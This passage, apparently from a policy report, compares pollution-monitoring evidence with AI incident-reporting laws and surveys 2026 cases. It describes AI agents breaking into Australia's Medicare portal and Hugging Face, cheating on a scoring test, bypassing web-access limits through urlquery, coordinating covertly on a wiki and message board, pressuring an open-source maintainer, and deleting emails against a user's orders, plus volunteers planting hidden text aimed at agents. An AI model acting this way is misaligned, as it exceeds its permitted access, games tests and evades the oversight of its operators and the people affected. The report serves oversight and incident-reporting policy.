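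The effect sizes are unlikely to hold elsewhere. Gujarat's regulator was unusually willing to punish, and had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment. In China, officials' careers depended partly on the readings. The American gap was much smaller than the Chinese one, although the two studies measured different things. But the motive probably applies more widely, since auditors and officials anywhere may distort a reading if their income or promotion depends on it.

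### Air readings from US embassies

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly air quality readings on Twitter from its own monitor. Other embassies followed, many of them in cities where residents had little reliable information. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, evaluated the programme at more than 40 diplomatic sites where monitoring had been poor. They found that it substantially reduced fine particles, and so the risk of early death. According to the University of Queensland, where La Nauze works, the study covered 36 of the 38 non-OECD countries where embassies were posting readings (*Real-time air quality data 'life saving'*, 2022). The university puts the health benefit for the median city at A$171 million a year.

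A monitor on an embassy roof can reduce pollution only if someone acts on its readings. Burke, an outside commentator quoted by Schoenberger, presumes that greater awareness of the pollution pushed local officials to act. That is plausible, but it is the least certain part of the argument. The State Department chose which embassies got monitors, so this was not a randomised experiment, and some cities might have been about to tackle their pollution anyway. The effect would probably be smaller in a city that already published good data.

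Host governments could not edit or switch off the embassy monitors, but the US government could, and in March 2025 it suspended public access to the data. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* had accepted their study of air pollution in five Indian cities, but withdrew its acceptance because readers could no longer obtain the raw data. *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, a review published in 2026, reports that the monitoring itself also stopped.

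The embassies had given people in dozens of countries independent measurements, but those people had no legal right to them. A foreign government that publishes measurements as a favour can withdraw them without consulting the people who use them.

### Public complaints about polluting plants

The embassy study does not show whether data have an effect on their own or only when someone uses them to pressure officials. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested the second possibility in China, with industrial plants whose violations were already public. They randomly varied which plants were the subject of appeals to the regulator, and whether those appeals were made publicly on social media or privately.

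Public appeals reduced violations and emissions substantially, while private appeals about the same kind of violation had a smaller effect. The regulator received a complaint either way, so the difference must come mainly from the audience. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public appeals made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about public unrest. The team also varied the number of "likes" and "shares" on the appeals, and more visible appeals raised the likelihood of a written response by 40% and of an on-site investigation by 65%, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*.

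A regulator with a fixed number of inspectors might neglect other plants to deal with those named in complaints. To check this, the researchers targeted a larger share of plants in some prefectures than in others. If inspectors had only moved from one plant to another, untargeted plants should have become dirtier in the prefectures with a larger share of targets, but they did not.

Publishing the violations was not enough to achieve these reductions, because the data were available for the untargeted plants too. Someone had to find a violation and complain about it publicly. The 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement* notes that the appeals went through officially sanctioned channels. A government that punished people for complaining could publish the same data and achieve much smaller reductions.

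Public ratings may also help a regulator act on its own measurements. The pollution board in the Indian state of Maharashtra publishes ratings of large plants, from one star to five, based on government tests. J-PAL reports that in a pilot, plants with public ratings were more likely to receive a legally actionable notice. This shows that the regulator responded, though not yet that pollution fell.

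### When published readings do harm

A false published pollution reading can be worse than none if people trust it, because without official figures they might judge the smog by looking outside. After Chinese cities automated their monitors, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters. Greenstone and colleagues infer that the earlier figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

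False readings can also send inspectors to the wrong place. When cities signed contracts with their monitoring firms, they took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with companies 30 to 45 kilometres away. Enforcement against the more distant companies increased, although Fisman and colleagues found that these tended to be smaller and less polluting. Cleaner readings gave cities less reason to act against the large polluters near the stations.

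Even accurate figures can mislead if they cover only part of the time. American cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so someone with asthma who relied on them might have received fewer warnings on unmonitored days, when the air was dirtier.

Evidence that publishing complete and accurate readings does harm is harder to find. People may misunderstand a reading and flee, and evacuations can kill, as the one at Fukushima did. Even officials misread the helicopter measurement at Three Mile Island, so residents who saw only a number could easily misread it too. That risk is a better reason to publish the location and circumstances of each reading than to withhold it.

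Another drawback follows from the Chinese experiment. If regulators respond to complaints because they fear unrest, they will tend to deal first with pollution that people notice and share online. Black smoke is easy to photograph, while benzene at a harmful concentration may be impossible to see or smell. An agency that set its priorities by public pressure could therefore act on a smoky plant and neglect a more dangerous one that emits benzene.

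## What companies must report about AI systems

Unlike the researchers who exposed false pollution figures in Gujarat and China, governments seldom have a second measurement of what AI systems do. They know mainly what companies tell them, and for most AI systems the duty to report is new, narrow or still a proposal. The reporting duty with the longest record covers fully or partly self-driving cars.

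### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 carmakers and technology companies to report crashes. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human remains responsible, and automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves.

Under the original order, a company had to send a first report within one day of learning of a serious crash, and a fuller one within ten days. A crash was serious if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies reported less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. A crash counted if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it was off at impact. Without this rule, a company could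 have left out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver too late.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed these terms. Companies had five days to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash whose only consequence was a tow, and they had to report minor crashes of automated systems only if property damage exceeded $1,000. The longer deadline does little harm to the statistics, but investigators may arrive too late to examine the car or the road.

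NHTSA publishes the reports as a spreadsheet, which makes this one of the more open reporting systems for any hazard. But companies can ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the system was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely withheld the written account, so the public can see how many crashes it reported but not how they happened.

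The counts are also hard to compare between companies. In the first ten months or so, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance, and 273 of them (70%) involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer might hear of a crash only if the customer complained. Companies only have to report crashes they know about, so a company that collects less data has less to report.

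In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. NHTSA could detect the delay because the reports included the crash dates. If a company never reported a crash, NHTSA would have no report to check, though crashes tend to leave other evidence, such as a damaged car, an injured person or a police report.

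### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order required. Both that report and a follow-up ten days later described the collision but left out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging on the day of the first report, according to an investigation that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In video calls with officials that day, Cruise staff played the footage over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging.

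California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

NHTSA learned of the crash within a day, which was the order's first purpose. But the form the operator filled in gave a poor account of what the car had done after the impact, which was the part most relevant to whether the car was safe. Officials found out because there was video and more than one agency was asking. The penalties were modest for a company of this size, and losing the permits probably did it far more harm.

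### Laws for general AI models

Three laws now set reporting duties for developers of the most capable general AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
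- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

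Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to report "serious incidents". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

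| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order, as amended in 2025 | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | NHTSA | Each report, minus what the company may withhold |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
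| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No right to see reports |

A developer that reports an incident to California tells the public much less than a carmaker that reports to NHTSA a crash that only dented a bumper. Withholding the method is justified when a model has broken into a system, because a detailed account could help someone repeat it. But that risk hardly justifies withholding the name of the company whose model did it.

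The reporting triggers are the more serious limitation. They suit disasters, but the incidents governments had to deal with in 2026 were much smaller.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States).

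Without an account or password, the agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent also visited three other Australian health and crime statistics sites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it had accessed only public information on those sites.

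OpenAI found the breach in a review of past agent activity that it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

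Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about OpenAI's delay in notifying the government and announced an inquiry that would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. His complaint about the delay was fair, as Marles had even met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

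But a stricter deadline would have removed only part of the delay. From the breach to the email took 83 days:

54 days until OpenAI had documented the breach + 29 days until it told Australia = 83 days.

If the deadlines had run from 12 August, the email would have been due by day 69 under California's 15-day limit and by day 57 under New York's 72-hour limit. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known about the breach. California and New York would probably not have required a report at all, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was slight. The flaw stayed open for 88 days, during which a criminal could also have used it.

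The government was also slow. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI's email. On 18 September, officials were worried that OpenAI would go public first. The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. The Australian public learned of it on 24 September. A government that learns of an incident from a developer has its own reasons to delay publication, particularly if the incident reveals a security flaw in its own website.

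On 10 November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. The review's wording seems weaker. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, says the review asks the government to *consider* mandatory reporting. HeadTopics reports that the government has not settled the deadline and that companies which report in time should get some protection from penalties. It also says the full review was still unpublished. Legislation is expected in 2027.

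The plan also includes a new regulator that could test models itself, and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A criminal penalty might make developers more careful, but it could also discourage them from searching old records for breaches nobody else has noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in such a search. The promised protection for timely reports is therefore important, and it would be safer if it covered incidents a company discovers late through its own review.

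### Undetected visits to Indian systems

India's cyber incident agency, CERT-In, reported a similar pattern in an advisory of 15 October. It had received "multiple voluntary disclosures" from AI developers whose models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi, who quote the advisory in The New Indian Express, write that the models used passwords and connection settings that organisations had left exposed to read business records, some personal or confidential. In every case the developer disclosed the incident after an internal review, and none of the affected organisations seems to have noticed it.

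The advisory names no developer, model or victim. A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that most victims were in IT services and finance (*CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*). One victim was an IT company in Noida, near Delhi, that had once done work for an American firm. An agent using information from the American firm got into the Indian company's systems.

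Since 2022, India has required organisations to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them, one of the shortest deadlines anywhere. The duty falls on the organisation that suffers the incident, which has nothing to report if it never notices. Ravindran and Joshi propose extending the duty to any developer whose model reaches an outside system. The developer held the information in all the cases CERT-In described, although reporting would still depend on the developer checking it.

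In November CERT-In issued guidelines on auditing AI systems. They apply the six-hour deadline to AI incidents, require organisations to keep security logs for at least 180 days, and cover foreign companies that offer AI services to Indian users. The log requirement is perhaps the most useful, because an affected organisation could then check a developer's account months later. In the Medicare case, staff at Services Australia checked their own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI said. OpenAI's email arrived on day 83, so logs kept for only 90 days would barely have lasted long enough.

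It is unclear how binding the guidelines are. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* notes that the 107-page document does not state its legal basis, a start date or any penalties.

The Indian cases may also be a small part of the total. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive whose company sells security services, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. Combining the companies' reports with other documented cases, he counts over 80 incidents and estimates that about half reached an outside party. The gap between 30 and 80 depends heavily on what he counts as one incident, and nobody can settle the number without a common definition.

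### The American definition of a control incident

The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a definition on 16 October. Their joint document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies call these "super intelligence" or "SI" agents because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

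The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definition. An "SI control incident" has three elements:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor an adversary instructed them to do so.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or keep humans in oversight.

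A control incident originates with an AI system and, unlike an ordinary cyber incident, need not target a computer system. An agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment or contacting an outsider without permission. The definition does not require harm, so it would cover much that the California law leaves out. The Medicare breach would very probably qualify, since OpenAI has said that its models took actions the company did not intend.

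The second element is the most debatable. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the document treats the agent's action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. The distinction helps engineers, because a model that misbehaves without such instructions needs a different fix from one that an attacker can redirect. It matters less to the organisation whose files the agent opened. It also leaves the developer some room for interpretation, because usually only the developer has the full record of what the agent read before it acted.

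Three of the ten voluntary incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover reporting. Developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties whose systems it only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. They should also inform the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible" (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

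The document tells developers to inform victims, so a TechRadar article is only partly right to object that it leaves them out. But the document offers little to an organisation that wants to detect an agent's visit itself. The article recommends that companies watch their own records of logins and access permissions, which the visiting agent does not write.

A law firm writing in The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark in contracts and lawsuits. That would give them some force without a statute, at least against developers with something to lose in court. Congress is also considering a bill that would require AI companies to report security incidents within 72 hours, but only if they are large suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

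### Reporting near misses

The US agencies define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be an agent that tried to reach the internet but was blocked. A developer may see many blocked attempts for every successful one, and a regulator who hears only about the successful ones learns of a weakness after it has harmed someone.

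Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, bases its case on a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. In July, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm and published an account of the episode. The article treats this as a near miss, but it would probably count as an incident under the American definition because the agents had already exceeded their limits. Two countries that defined "incident" and "near miss" in these different ways could not combine their figures.

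The article proposes a short common record for each event. The record would state the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence, how someone detected and stopped it, any effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended. Such a record matters more for AI than for most machines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that, according to participants in a NIST workshop, an AI system may behave differently when investigators recreate a similar situation. Investigators may therefore be unable to reproduce an incident that the developer recorded badly.

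American aviation has a system that encourages people to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to send accounts of near misses to NASA, which does not run an airline or punish anyone. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. In medicine, doctors and patients can report a harmful drug or device to the US Food and Drug Administration as well as the manufacturer. California's AI law similarly lets members of the public also report critical safety incidents to the state.

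Neither model transfers easily to AI. A pilot knows when two aircraft have nearly collided, and a patient usually knows that something is wrong, but the organisations in India did not know that an agent had visited them. The developer would therefore have to report most of the near misses, and it has a commercial interest in keeping the count low.

Another difficulty is that a regulator with a small staff could easily receive more reports than it could read. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. At a hypothetical rate of one near miss per million runs, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. Developers could send routine cases as monthly totals, as carmakers do with minor crashes, and full records only when an agent came close to an outside system or tried to evade its monitors.

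*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from NIST's May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Most near misses would fit better in the exchange, because the purpose is to learn from them and companies would share fewer of them under threat of punishment. In November, NIST announced plans for a group in which organisations can exchange such lessons and for new guidance on AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

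Readers would need to treat any published count of near misses as cautiously as NHTSA's crash figures. A developer that searched its records thoroughly would report more events than one that hardly looked, and could appear more dangerous. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to state how many runs it examined and how, so that readers could compare rates instead of totals.

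## How outsiders detected AI agents in 2026

Services Australia and the Indian organisations in CERT-In's advisory learned from the developers that AI agents had entered their systems. In several other cases in 2026, outsiders found the agents on their own, using a victim's records, traces on public websites, or screenshots that users had posted. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The year's cases mostly support this, because outsiders often found the agents months late and could not always tell whose they were.

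### Hugging Face's own records

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face's discovery comes close to independent detection, because the agents had left traces on servers that OpenAI did not control.

OpenAI had also received an alert about unusual network activity before the attack. The staff who responded traced the activity to evaluations and decided they did not need to stop the run. They identified the source correctly but misjudged the danger, which is an easy mistake if tests often set off such alerts.

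A server's records show which requests arrived, when, and from which internet address, but not how many agents were behind them or what the agents were trying to achieve. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could answer some of these questions because it had access to internal transcripts. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* puts the number of agents that carried out the hack at roughly 1,200, but this is probably the number that used the board.

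The transcripts also gave METR evidence about the agents' motives. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the episode began when agents cheated on a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own servers.

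METR interpreted the evidence independently, but that evidence came from OpenAI. Access to the records of one incident also may not reveal another. The reports that OpenAI and METR published in late August do not explicitly mention a second large group of agents, which had spent several weeks posting on a public wiki. OpenAI employees appear to have looked at that wiki in June.

### Thousands of posts on an old wiki

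A few researchers found the second group of agents in public data, and Reuters reported their findings in early September. The agents had used a 25-year-old German-language wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers recovered about 18,000 posts, signed with more than 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. The wiki received about 13,000 edits in one week in June.

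The agents were doing a timed exercise in looking up information on the web. They had permission to read websites but not to write on them, but they used the wiki to exchange answers anyway. The wiki's administrator noticed the many new pages and began deleting them, probably taking them for spam. The wiki's software keeps old versions of most pages, so the researchers could restore nearly everything.

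To find out who ran the agents, the researchers combined several clues:

- Many of the agents called themselves OpenAI agents, though anyone can choose such a name.
- Of roughly 17,000 edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI uses it, but so do many other companies.
- Within minutes of an edit, the tool that ChatGPT uses to read web pages usually opened the same page.
- From 21 June, people using internet addresses registered to OpenAI visited the wiki. The agents stopped posting almost completely the next day.

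The visits from OpenAI's own addresses are the strongest clue, because an outside customer using OpenAI's models would not explain them. OpenAI later acknowledged the wiki, so the attribution to OpenAI is about as certain as any outsiders can make. The researchers still could not see the agents' reasoning and do not know whether the exercise was part of training or a test.

From 24 May, anyone with a web browser could read the posts, but the public did not hear of them for more than three months. The posts were on an almost abandoned wiki, so they gave no warning until someone happened to look there.

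Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent within hours and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By 10 September, the group said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

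The original researchers had by then added 10 websites to their report, while Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026) gave a minimum of 12. The three figures probably overlap and depend on how sure someone has to be before counting a site. Most finds were a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell which company ran them.

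A search for known names and phrases mainly finds agents that resemble those already known. Another developer's agents might write differently or leave no messages. People can also imitate the agents once their names are public, so a post that appeared after the report is weaker evidence than one from June. Volunteers search where they choose, as Safecast's drivers do, so a website missing from their list may be one that nobody has checked.

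### Scans on urlquery.net

The wiki showed only what agents had chosen to write to one another. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit research lab Transluce, instead used the public records of urlquery.net. This security service opens a web address for a user and reports what it finds. Agents used it to get around limits on their own internet access, and many of their requests remained in the records, with dates.

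The researchers published about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, made between November 2025 and September 2026. They graded their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. In the first clear case, on 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly unusual ways of getting them as each attempt failed. This happened about two months before the start of the earliest incident then known. From mid-April the records contain thousands of similar requests.

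The evidence from November is weaker. It consists of bursts of requests for theme park statistics and Thai government data, some of which came from the same sources that agents turned to later. But these requests were simpler, and a person with a short program could perhaps have made them.

In May and June, agents looking up public data also tried to break into three websites after ordinary methods had failed. The sites belonged to the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics service Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues found only a small number of attempts and no sign that any had succeeded. Because the agents' task had nothing to do with cybersecurity, a developer that watched its agents closely only during cybersecurity tests would have missed these attempts.

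The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the wiki agents because the targets, methods and timing matched. The number of urlquery requests also fell sharply on the same day as the number of wiki posts. This is good evidence of a common source, since two unrelated groups would be unlikely to stop together. The evidence does not cover the library in New Mexico, which the researchers could not link to the agents as directly.

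On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had entered government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. However, the three sites do not include the Medicare portal. The public scans recorded failed attempts on one Australian body but apparently not the successful break-in at another. Urlquery allows private scans, and agents could have used other services, so the public scans do not show that every attempt failed.

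The agents' methods became more aggressive between November and June, so Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to get around restrictions over one or more training runs. They stress that the evidence does not prove this, because the later scans may come from different models or harder tasks. Only the developer's training records could settle the question.

On 25 September, Transluce announced that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to break into the website of the US Department of Education. According to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*, OpenAI confirmed this the same day and said that its agents had also meddled with the sites of the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but had not breached any of the three.

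### The volunteers who answered the agents

Swarmchasers caught another group of agents while they were still active. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the volunteers recorded more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were looking for public details, such as the number of entrances or parking areas at a place. When Amap blocked them, some tried to get around the restrictions and obtained part of the information.

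The volunteers examined 17 message inboxes that the agents had used and traced them all to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong. A server's address identifies the company that owns the server but not necessarily the customer using it. In this case, Tencent acknowledged that the activity came from tests of external models and that some agents had browsed websites in unintended ways. It said it had found no evidence of deliberate coordination against a particular service and no confirmed intrusion. Nobody outside Tencent has identified the models.

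The volunteers then published a first account on 4 October, while the agents were still active, and noticed signs that some agents had found it. They also added text to websites, hidden from human visitors, that advertised a messaging service for agents. The text included some false claims, such as that the service had already helped other agents retrieve information.

Messages began arriving on 7 October. According to *Rogue AI's Day at the Zoo* (2026), published by the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily, 10 had arrived by the next morning, all in Mandarin, and the total reached 33. The volunteers answered questions and asked the agents about their tasks and instructions. One agent said it was checking map information but declined to describe its systems, citing security. The volunteers later conceded that "it was not a good idea to be misleading".

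The false text makes the messages much harder to interpret. They show that some agents will write to a stranger who offers help. But because the volunteers advertised that help, the number of messages does not measure how often agents would look for it unprompted.

The intervention may also have changed the agents' other actions. An agent that had read about the investigation might have become more careful, and one that received an answer from the volunteers no longer had to get it from Amap. If Tencent was scoring the models on these questions, the volunteers' answers could have ended up in its results. The last recorded activity was on 8 October, the day after the first messages arrived. The volunteers could not tell whether the agents stopped because Tencent intervened or because the tests were over.

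The attempts recorded before 4 October are the most reliable evidence. The tracing to Tencent's servers is also fairly reliable, because it did not depend on anything the agents had read or believed.

The agents' own statements are less reliable. When the volunteers asked the agents for their names, many answered Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. Fat Tail Daily takes this as a sign that a Chinese developer had trained its model on Claude's output. But some of the agents could have been Claude, since Tencent said it was testing other companies' models. An agent could also have given a wrong name for some other reason.

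### Tracing agents to a company

The investigations were better at showing that agents had been active than at showing who had run them.

| Activity | What linked it to a company | What the company confirmed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on the German wiki | Names, cloud addresses, visits from OpenAI's own addresses | OpenAI acknowledged the wiki | Whether it was training or a test |
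| Attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute | Same targets, methods and timing as the wiki agents | OpenAI acknowledged its involvement in Australia | Whether agents made other attempts through private scans |
| Requests to Amap | Servers of Tencent Cloud | Tencent said it was testing external models | Which models |
| Searches of historical newspapers through urlquery | Nothing | Nothing | Model and operator |

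The newspaper searches appear in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of findings by Transluce and volunteers. In another case on the list, agents used public web services to work on a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a published test for AI models. Researchers could recognise the question, but this did not help them identify the operator because anyone can run a published test.

The list also shows that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. A volunteer post of 14 October describes how models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get around website restrictions during public tests, though it does not establish that any succeeded.

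Outsiders have probably found only a small part of what happened. Common Dreams relays a report by Axios, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These include incidents in internal tests that may have left no public trace. The figure cannot be compared directly with a list of affected websites, because one website may account for thousands of incidents. OpenAI has said that its own review will take months.

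### Users' reports on X

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for a different kind of incident, in which people notice that an AI system they are using has acted against their wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from UK AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory works and defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. The Observatory also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only concealment or only an unintended goal.

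The published count covers posts on the social network X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

1. A program collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with a word suggesting deception, disobedience or shock. Each post had to include an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap AI model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept any doubtful ones. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the posts and screenshots and gave each a score of up to 9. Only 895 scored 5 or more.
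4. The researchers merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The paper's summary describes the 183,420 posts as transcripts, but they are only the posts that passed the first rough filter. Fewer than one in 200 of them later scored 5 or more.

In the highest-scoring incident, which received an 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software project. After the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Another agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user was telling it to stop, and a third deleted a system that held 2.5 years of student work. Serious harm was rare, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues admit that misunderstood instructions may explain some of the worst losses better than scheming does.

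Nearly three-quarters of the incidents, 516 of the 698, scored exactly 5. The researchers' rules allow that score when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. If the model had scored slightly more strictly, most of the incidents would not have been counted. The 182 that scored 6 or more are a safer count of clear cases.

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two human experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 with the experts' joint scores, the best result of nine models. That is respectable, but 52 hand-picked posts are too few to reveal a rare error that matters a great deal here. Suppose the model wrongly accepted one harmless post in 1,000. Then

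183,420 × 1/1,000 ≈ 180

of the 895 accepted reports would be false, or about a fifth. The scoring model also comes from Anthropic, whose systems appear in many of the reports. Any leniency towards its own family would distort comparisons between companies more than the total.

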